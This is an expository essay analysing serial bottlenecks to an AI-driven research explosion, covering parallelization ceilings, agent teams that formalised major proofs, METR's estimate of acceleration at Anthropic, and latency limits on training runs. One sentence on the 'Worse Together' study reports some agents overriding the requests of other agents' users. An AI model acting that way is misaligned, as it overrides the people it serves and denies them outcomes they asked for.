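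A ceiling can also come from tasks that AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives one for the period before full automation. Let *L* be the number of human researchers and α the share of research tasks that AI can perform. A third quantity, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is below 1, then even with unlimited computing power

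research capacity ≤ *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 100 times the human workforce when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. Running more copies of the same AI doesn't change this limit, but a more capable AI raises it.

Economists have found that this kind of ceiling needn't prevent an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. Growth becomes infinite in the model within six years, and bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. But full automation would remove only the ceiling from human-only tasks. Trammell's would remain, because AI researchers would still have to wait for results and coordinate their work.

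### Experiments and coordination

Trammell gives two reasons why the ceiling exists. One is the serial depth of experiments, which extra chips can't remove.

A company also cannot avoid working in sequence by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each number in a model with 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a cube so large that light would need more than 10^(1 trillion) years to cross it. No laboratory would search this way, but the example shows why researchers need intermediate results to narrow down the possibilities.

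The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can think of a million different things worth doing, divide the work sensibly, learn from each other's results and combine them. Some of that coordination has to happen in sequence. If each person can combine ten reports into one, merging the findings of a million researchers takes six successive rounds.

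AI systems may coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with the same weights and background information, so they don't need years of education or an introduction to the project. They can share code, experiment logs and other results in machine-readable form. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. The company would then have to keep improving its methods, because a fast-growing workforce would eventually reach even a very high ceiling.

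Better coordination does little to shorten experiments. One project can keep only about *W*/*D* workers busy, where *W* is its total work and *D* is its depth. Good coordination lets a laboratory approach that number. To exceed it, the laboratory has to shorten the chain of dependent steps, as the simulator does for the robot factory, or find more projects worth doing at the same time.

### Wide and deep trees of ideas

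How much a larger workforce helps also depends on how ideas build on each other. Suppose two research programmes each need 1,000 ideas, and each idea takes one researcher a week. In both programmes, the ideas form layers, and each idea requires the results of the layer before. The wide programme has ten layers of 100 ideas, while the deep programme has 100 layers of ten.

| Researchers | Wide programme | Deep programme |
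|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 weeks |
| 10 | 100 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 10 weeks | 100 weeks |

An economist who studied teams of one to ten people would find λ = 1 in both programmes. The economist could not tell from those data that a team of 100 could finish the wide programme ten times faster than a team of ten, but the deep programme no faster.

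Dead ends make larger teams more useful than the table suggests. If researchers must try ten candidates to find each idea that works, the deep programme can employ 100 people instead of ten. It still takes 100 weeks, because the failed attempts can run in parallel with the successful ones and so don't add depth.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) draws a similar contrast for crash programmes to build advanced AI. When several approaches look promising, a project can put large resources into all of them at once and survive if one fails. Extra money speeds up the project much less when each sub-problem depends on the last. Slow feedback can also delay the whole project, for example when a sub-problem requires long training in the physical world.

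Faster researchers shorten both kinds of programme if each week's work is all thinking. At 43 times human speed, the earlier estimate for the fastest AI service of 2026, the wide programme would take under two days and the deep one 16 days. But if half of each week goes to an experiment that can't be sped up, the deep programme would still take 51 weeks.

AI research probably includes both independent problems and problems that depend on earlier results. Ways of speeding up separate parts of a training program may have little to do with each other, so different teams can find them at the same time. But a new way of training reasoning models may reveal problems that nobody could have studied before it existed. A company with millions of AI researchers and few fast experiments would choose to pursue many independent improvements first, and the ceiling on parallel research would matter more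 once these began to run out.

### Long thought by one mind

A stronger claim is that some discoveries need years of thought by a single person. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued this about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thinks advances like Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry are hard to make unless a researcher withdraws for several years to rethink the basic concepts.

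Soares illustrates the problem with a project that needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Forty people could finish the project in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 40 million people couldn't finish it any sooner. If powerful AI were 26 years away, losing two years would leave too little time for the long pieces, even if all of the divisible work got done in exchange.

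These figures are hypothetical and concern making AI safe rather than more capable. One commenter replied that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering work is usually easier to divide among people, as rapid progress in wartime suggests. Much of AI research is closer to engineering, so the argument is a better reason to worry about safety research during a fast takeoff than to expect a slow takeoff.

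Soares's 25 years is also a figure for a human thinker. An AI that could do the same thinking at 43 times human speed, working day and night, would get through 25 years of working days in about seven weeks. At the standard speed of a leading model in 2026, it would take nearly two years. This assumes that an AI can sustain a single line of thought that long and produce insights as good as Einstein's. If it can, theoretical work may speed up more than most research, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

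Some of the delay comes from waiting for a new generation of researchers, and faster thinking might not remove it. Soares suggests that new fields often start with flawed concepts, and that a younger generation then learns enough from them to understand the problem but is fresh enough to find a better approach. AI researchers might go through this turnover much faster if a company could train new systems on the latest ideas without passing on old habits. Copies of an existing system would be less suitable because they would all start with the same habits.

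Adding more thinkers working alone helps only up to a point. Suppose each follows a separate path that is equally likely to take any length of time between 5 and 30 years. One thinker would need 17.5 years on average. The quickest of ten would need a little over 7 years, and the quickest of 100 about 5 years and 3 months. Even with a million thinkers, the quickest would still need at least 5 years.

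The forum thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* collects ideas for helping theorists work faster. One is to relieve them of every other task, from cooking to looking up facts, and to provide experts who can answer questions immediately. Abundant AI labour could supply most of this help. But by Amdahl's law, a theorist who spends half the day on hard thinking could at most work twice as fast. Another contributor proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams with varied skills, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed.

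### Better, more varied researchers

The small-team strategy depends on the teams failing for different reasons. If each of a hundred teams had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If they all had the same blind spots, and so succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 1%.

Copies of today's AI models are closer to the second case. Trammell observes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. Further training, and systems that keep learning from their own experience, could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. That would raise the ceiling, because more researchers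 could contribute something different.

AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, models that count only the number of researchers underestimate the effect of more capable AI. Trammell agrees that each copy could become more intelligent. He adds that AI researchers presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies, and that some growth models suggest their staying would help technology a great deal.

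The most direct evidence concerns research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much extra computing power for experiments an AI system's choices are worth, compared with human experts' choices. This multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model, each doubling would take about 8 points. With the faster rate, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%.

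That large change weakens the argument that a limit on useful headcount would prevent an explosion. The result assumes taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on the test, which doesn't measure every part of taste.

Better taste can also reduce the number of rounds a discovery takes, by avoiding detours and choosing experiments that settle several questions at once. If taste let a laboratory skip half the layers of the deep programme, the work would take 50 weeks instead of 100. Each further halving would require an equally large improvement in judgement, and each remaining experiment would still take as long as before.

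If AI agents could share memories as easily as they now share files, many more of them could be useful at once, but experiments would cause more of the remaining delay. If half of each week in the deep programme goes to an experiment, a million researchers with perfect shared memory and instant thought would still need 50 weeks.

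## What large teams of AI agents show

In 2026, AI companies put hundreds or thousands of agents to work on single problems, and some of these teams finished in days what would have taken people years. The largest projects were in mathematics, so they are better evidence of how well AI systems can divide and coordinate their thinking than of how long those systems have to wait for experiments.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

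The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years when a team of AI agents settled it in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes their proof that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force acts on it.

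OpenAI started its agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, in groups whose members could send each other messages. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. OpenAI also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. After the groups had explored different approaches, OpenAI collected their most useful ideas and shared them between groups. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer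 can check every step.

Some of this work had to happen in order. OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler solution, and it couldn't share the groups' ideas until the groups had produced them. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, 50 of the 88 hours had passed before the main effort began. But pursuing a proof and a disproof at once was faster than trying one after the other would have been.

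Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work. This is an upper estimate because many agents joined partway through. If most worked only for the last 38 hours, the total was closer to 43 years. Counting tokens gives a larger estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, that is more than 1,000 years of work at 250 working days per year.

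The running time also limits the length of any chain of reasoning in the project. At 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of OpenAI's leading model that summer, a model can write about 17 million tokens in 88 hours, or 34 working days' worth of thought. Even at 750 tokens per second, the limit would be just under two working years, however many agents the reasoning passed through. This counts against the idea that major theoretical advances need decades of consecutive thought, although one case can't rule it out for other problems.

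However, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, including published mathematics on the problem. Credit for the newer ideas is disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If their ideas did reach the model, some of the work behind the proof was done outside the 88 hours.

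OpenAI didn't report trying a smaller team on the same problem. A hundred agents might have needed a month or several years, or might never have found the proof. We can't tell which from the Euler result, because that problem was easier and its solution gave the larger team a head start.

### Proofs with a plan

Two other projects began with proofs that people had already written. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, took 24 days to formalise it, meaning that they rewrote it in Lean. The result has 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

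The agents received a blueprint at the start that draws on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have made it public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom's system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

A blueprint removes much of the waiting that the original research involved. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that all but the simplest kind of finite simple group have an even number of elements. Each of these groups therefore contains a symmetry that cancels itself out when applied twice, and such symmetries became central to the classification. The agents didn't have to work in historical order. In Lean, an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it, as long as someone proves it before the end. One agent can show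 that B follows from A while another is still proving A.

This only works if the plan is right. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false, and that fixing the proof required a new theorem, which Axiom worked out with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Work on other milestones could continue in the meantime, but the classification couldn't be completed until the proof was fixed.

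Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof for years, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the Claude agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument.

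Even with a written proof to follow, the agents needed to coordinate well. Early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The Prove2Me platform solved this problem by keeping a shared map of the proof. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. The platform stored each statement separately from its proof so that many agents could work without editing the same files.

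In Anthropic's timeline of the project, several large supporting results come before the final theorem, and the last stage is a recheck of the whole proof. At least that recheck had to wait until everything else was done. On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems that counted towards the result fell because the plan's structure had changed.

AI research rarely has such a plan. If a laboratory knew which 29,500 small results would lead to a better model, it could assign them all at once, but much of its work is finding out what to try next. Lean can also check each proof when an agent submits it, whereas a laboratory often has to train a model to learn whether an idea works. Both differences make large teams look more useful in these projects than they would be in AI research.

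### A thousand agents on the same theorem

In November, Anthropic had a much larger team redo the Fermat proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them.

Anthropic gave the team a final theorem and 59 milestones to prove. It also provided a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results that the September project had already proved. One agent led the team and assigned tasks to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. There were nearly 17 agents for each statement, so they had to divide the milestones further to keep all the agents busy.

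The first obstacle to a large team was the capacity of the single machine that all the agents shared. It reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine, which raised the number of agents that could work together by a factor of ten. This ordinary engineering is a simple example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

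The two Fermat projects are the closest thing here to a comparison between team sizes.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,400 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The November team was 9.2 times faster than the September team. It needed about a third as many tokens, probably more because of the newer model and the 47 ready-made results than because of the team's size. It also wrote about three times as many tokens per second, but it had at least ten times as many agents, so each agent wrote much more slowly than in September.

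In November the average agent wrote about 19 tokens per second. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, could write about 70. If the new model could write at a similar speed, the average agent spent only a little over a quarter of its time writing. It may have spent the rest waiting for Lean to check its code or for other agents to finish, or it may have had nothing useful to do. Faster computers would shorten the checks, but only a better division of the work would help agents with nothing to do.

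The comparison is consistent with a wide range of values for the parallelization penalty, λ. Suppose the September team had 50 agents, so the November team was 20 times as large. If team size accounted for the whole 9.2-fold speedup, λ would be about 0.74. If it accounted only for the threefold increase in tokens per second, λ would be about 0.37. Forecasters use values from 0.5 to 0.7, which fall within that range, but the comparison only weakly supports them because so many other things changed between the projects.

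Even the largest of these teams was small compared with those in takeoff forecasts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply 20 million researchers, 2,000 times the number of agents that solved Navier–Stokes. These projects were too small to show whether coordination becomes harder at a million agents than at ten thousand.

### When agents get in each other's way

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic found that AI agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. They have trouble when they have to work as long-term colleagues with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. The November experiment avoided much of this difficulty by having one leader and 999 helpers.

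Software work can also be divided well among agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code without active human supervision, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor.

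Other teams did worse than a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the users as a group got worse results when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Larger teams sometimes stalled, and some agents overrode the requests of other agents' users.

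The remedies depended on the task. When the agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results. When group orders failed, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more orders than trying again did. These failures partly reflect conflicts between users, which matter less when all the agents work for one laboratory. But research teams also compete for shared resources, especially chips for experiments, and a laboratory with thousands of agents would need a way to settle those conflicts quickly.

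Communication doesn't have to take up much of a team's effort. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. At 500,000 tokens per working day, that is about one message for every 46 minutes of a researcher's work. This suggests the agents could get a lot done between messages, at least on a mathematical problem where different groups could follow separate approaches.

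### One long attempt or many short ones

The same choice between serial and parallel work arises inside a single model's reasoning. With a fixed number of tokens, a model can write one long attempt at a problem or many short ones. Longer reasoning did better in the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, but the better method depends on how many steps the problem requires and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

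Suppose a model can use 100,000 tokens, either on one attempt or on ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If a solution takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning in sequence, none of the short attempts can finish, however many are run. If it takes 8,000 tokens and each short attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is right.

The model then has to pick out the right answer. If 20% of attempts are right but 30% make the same mistake, a vote among many attempts will probably choose the mistake. A proof checker removes this problem because it accepts only valid proofs, so parallel attempts are especially valuable in formal mathematics. A laboratory choosing between ten ideas for training a model has no such checker and may have to spend days of computing time testing them.

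Agent teams can combine the two methods, since one agent can continue from another's notes. The September Fermat project relied on this, because agents could use any theorem that another agent had finished. A team can work through a longer chain of reasoning than any one agent could, but the steps still happen one after another. A study that compares the two methods at equal token counts leaves out the difference in waiting time. In the example, the long attempt takes ten times as long as the short ones if the short ones run side by side, so a laboratory in a hurry might accept a somewhat worse answer.

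### A test with NanoGPT

Trammell proposes an experiment to test how well AI research itself can be divided among agents. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time. Trammell suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. The results would show the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change that size.

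The test is hard to design mainly because progress gets harder as a project goes on. Suppose ten agents make training 10% more efficient in a day, and 100 agents make it 20% more efficient. The larger team achieves only twice as much with ten times the labour. This could be because its members duplicated each other's work, or because they quickly used up the easy improvements.

One way to tell these explanations apart would be to let the ten agents work for ten days, so that both teams put in 100 agent-days. If the small team also reached 20%, the growing difficulty of the problem would explain the whole shortfall. If it reached 30%, the 10-point difference would be the loss from working in parallel.

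If 100 agents had to share the chips that ten had used, they might fall behind while waiting to run experiments, and the test would measure a shortage of computing power. Keeping the number of chips per agent constant would avoid this. The test would still leave out much of the delay in developing leading models, because a small model trains much faster than a large one. A team of 1,000 that does well when it can run many rounds of experiments in a day might do much worse when each round takes a month.

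Trammell suggested in July 2026 that researchers could do this, and said the question had barely been studied. The mathematical projects of the following months don't answer it. The two Fermat runs used different models and different starting material, and neither Axiom nor OpenAI reported repeating its project with a different number of agents.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence about AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

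METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. An index combining many tests was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

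METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on their own, so the speedup came from people and AI working together. It can't show how a laboratory would perform if AI did all the research.

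Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against a serial limit just above the present pace. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory trying to go ten or a hundred times faster, because a delay that takes up 5% of the time today would be barely noticeable but would cap the speedup at 20 times.

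The twofold figure measures how quickly test scores rise. Scores could rise faster because researchers finish each task sooner or because AI agents work on more tasks at once, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses how much faster employees work, which it calls serial labour acceleration, to estimate how much faster AI progress would be.

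The distinction affects how far the trend can continue. If most of the gain came from running more agents, the trend could slow as the laboratory ran out of separate tasks to give them. If most of it came from faster work, the trend could continue until waiting for experiments took up most of the time. An AI company could tell which by recording how long comparable research tasks take from start to finish and how many run at once.

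## Communication latency and the shortest possible training run

Training a new AI system takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the previous one, so adding chips can shorten it only so far. The limit depends on the number of steps and how quickly thousands of chips can exchange results.

### Training as a chain of updates

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. They change all the weights slightly, which completes one update. The next gradient depends on the new weights, so the chips can't start calculating it until this update is finished.

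Chips can do much of the work within an update in parallel. Each group of chips processes part of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients. Larger batches let more chips work at once and reduce the number of updates. A run on 15 trillion tokens takes 15 million updates with batches of a million tokens, but 250,000 with batches of 60 million.

Increasing the batch size eventually brings diminishing returns, because a gradient is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll. Asking ten times as many people makes a small poll far more accurate but hardly changes the result of a large one. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the largest batch at which doubling the size still almost halves the number of updates.

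In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this trade-off, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, writes as

(*K*/*K*ₘᵢₙ − 1)(*D*/*D*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

Here *K* is the number of updates and *D* the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of quality. *K*ₘᵢₙ and *D*ₘᵢₙ are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is *D*ₘᵢₙ/*K*ₘᵢₙ.

| Batch size compared with the critical size | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
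|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| The same | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 10 times | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| 100 times | 1.01 × minimum | 101 × minimum |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of updates by 45% but takes 5.5 times as many tokens, and so 5.5 times as much computation. Training still needs a minimum number of updates, however large the batch is.

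Schaipp points out a flaw in the formula. It implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, whereas with the usual training methods the best batch grows with the amount of data. Schaipp instead models the model's error, or loss, as

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ

where *N* is the number of weights, *M* the batch size, *K* the number of updates, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. This version also has a floor. Even with an unlimited model and unlimited batches, the last term remains, so reaching a low enough loss takes some minimum number of updates.

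Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives their formula, in which the critical size grows with the 0.47th power of the number of tokens. Ten times as much data allows batches about three times as large, so training needs only 3.4 times as many sequential updates.

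*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a single run. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens, for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. If it also stopped growing in much longer runs, the number of updates would eventually rise in proportion to the data.

Developers of large models have used batches well above 17 million tokens. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) lists the batch sizes of published models. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, which takes at least 94,000 updates. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, or about 230,000 updates. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens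 in batches of up to 94.4 million, which takes at least 350,000 updates. Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the amount of data grew 110-fold, but the number of sequential updates grew only about fourfold.

Both Chinese models used batches more than twice the critical size that Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts for that much data. Either the formula, which was fitted to models with at most 1.2 billion weights, underestimates the critical size for large models, or the developers accepted some wasted computation to finish sooner.

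### From the number of updates to a minimum time

The floor on training time follows directly:

minimum training time = number of updates × least time per update

A training run of 250,000 updates takes 2.9 days at one second per update. Extra chips shorten this run only if they shorten each update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama training took about 6.2 seconds per update. At that pace, the same run would take 18 days.

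With enough chips, the arithmetic in an update would take almost no time, but the chips would still need time to pass results to each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate this delay in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. In their simplified model, the data passes forward through all the layers to make predictions and then backward to calculate the gradient. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications on each pass, one after the other, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in a row.

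Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each serial step. An A100 needs 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication, and the rest is for the communication between chips that also limits how fast a model can generate text. Each update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so 250,000 updates could finish in 15 minutes.

No developer could get close to this today, because it would take too many chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a batch of 94.4 million tokens requires about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Finishing the batch in one second would take about 14,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running at their theoretical top speed, and finishing it in 3.6 milliseconds would take nearly four million. The 3.6-millisecond batch would need many more in practice, because chips with so little work each would spend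 most of their time moving data.

### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. They measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that H100 chips would start to work less efficiently in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A larger run with the same deadline needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. The geometry behind Steinhardt's rule means that smaller pieces need more data for each operation, so below some size the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. The threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, because arithmetic speed improved more between the A100 and the H100 than the links between chips did.

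Past that point, extra chips still speed up training, but with diminishing returns. If efficiency falls with the cube root of the number of chips, a typical result in the model, then eight times as many chips do four times as much work in the same time. Developers can make up for the lost efficiency by spending more, but only up to the latency wall, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place at around 10³¹ FLOP.

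The wall exists because larger models need more updates. By a common rule, a developer should train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with *N* weights and batches of *M* tokens then needs 20*N*/*M* updates. If the model has *L* layers and each multiplication takes at least *t* seconds, each update takes at least 4*Lt* seconds, so

training time ≥ 80*NLt*/*M*

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a 9-microsecond delay and a three-month limit, the largest model a developer could train has about 440 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training a larger model by the same rule would take more than three months, however many chips the developer had.

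The largest possible run is proportional to

(*M* × training time / (*L* × *t*))²

so it shrinks with the square of the time allowed. For a takeoff, the interesting case is a much shorter deadline. If a run had to finish in one day, the wall would come down by a factor of about 8,000, to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is still more than 50 times the largest known run of 2024. To do so much arithmetic in a day would take 16 million H100s at top speed, so a developer in a hurry would run out of chips long before reaching the wall.

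The square also makes the estimate very uncertain, since a threefold error in the batch size changes the answer ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their figures could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. They also leave out chip failures and assume delays don't increase with the number of chips, which makes the limits too generous.

### Ways past the wall

Better hardware could raise the wall, but probably not far. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like present technology could cut latency by about tenfold at most, which would raise the wall a hundredfold. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance. Faster links and lower latency work best together. For H100s, the point at which efficiency falls would rise to 10²⁹ FLOP with lower latency alone, to 4 × 10²⁹ with the fastest links between all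 chips, and to 5 × 10³¹ with both.

Larger batches could help much more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of weights. Efficiency falls at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸ under Zhang and colleagues' formula, according to Epoch AI. It falls at 3 × 10³³ under a steeper rule that the company DeepSeek published in 2024. The limit therefore depends more on how the critical batch size grows, which is uncertain, than on signal speed.

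The other way around this limit is to make models shallower and wider. Chips can split the work of a wide layer and do it at the same time, but they have to compute the layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much making a model shallower reduces its quality, so they assumed that developers would keep adding layers as they had before.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers instead of the 100 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, and its largest batches are 24 times the size they assumed. Together these differences would raise the latency wall about 1,500-fold. But the formula for the wall also divides by the ratio of total to active weights, which is about 33 for this model, so the net increase would be about 45-fold. That would put the wall near 10³³ FLOP.

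Cost would stop developers well before then. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

Newer hardware has improved efficiency more than it has raised the latency wall. If exchanges took 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume, and multiplications were no faster than before, the total delay would fall from 9 microseconds to 6, and the wall would rise slightly more than twofold. NVIDIA's SuperPOD systems, which extend fast links to many more chips, could keep H100s efficient in training runs of up to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

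### Shortening the chain, and lengthening it

Several methods reduce the number of updates without changing the hardware. Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and doubled their size as the critical batch size grew. Their 1-billion-weight model reached a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. *Seesaw* (2025) reports a similar schedule that cut the serial running time by about 36% with no loss of quality. A developer can make each of these gains only once.

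A different way of calculating updates might save far more. Ordinary methods use only the slope of the error, while second-order methods also use its curvature, which lets them take longer steps safely. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), the second-order Gauss-Newton method reached a target loss in 54 updates with very large batches. Muon, which DeepSeek used for most of its model's weights, needed 16 times as many. But if each Gauss-Newton update took more than 16 times as long as a Muon update, the whole run would take longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that second-order methods will ever be practical for the largest models, because calculating the full curvature is normally intractable.

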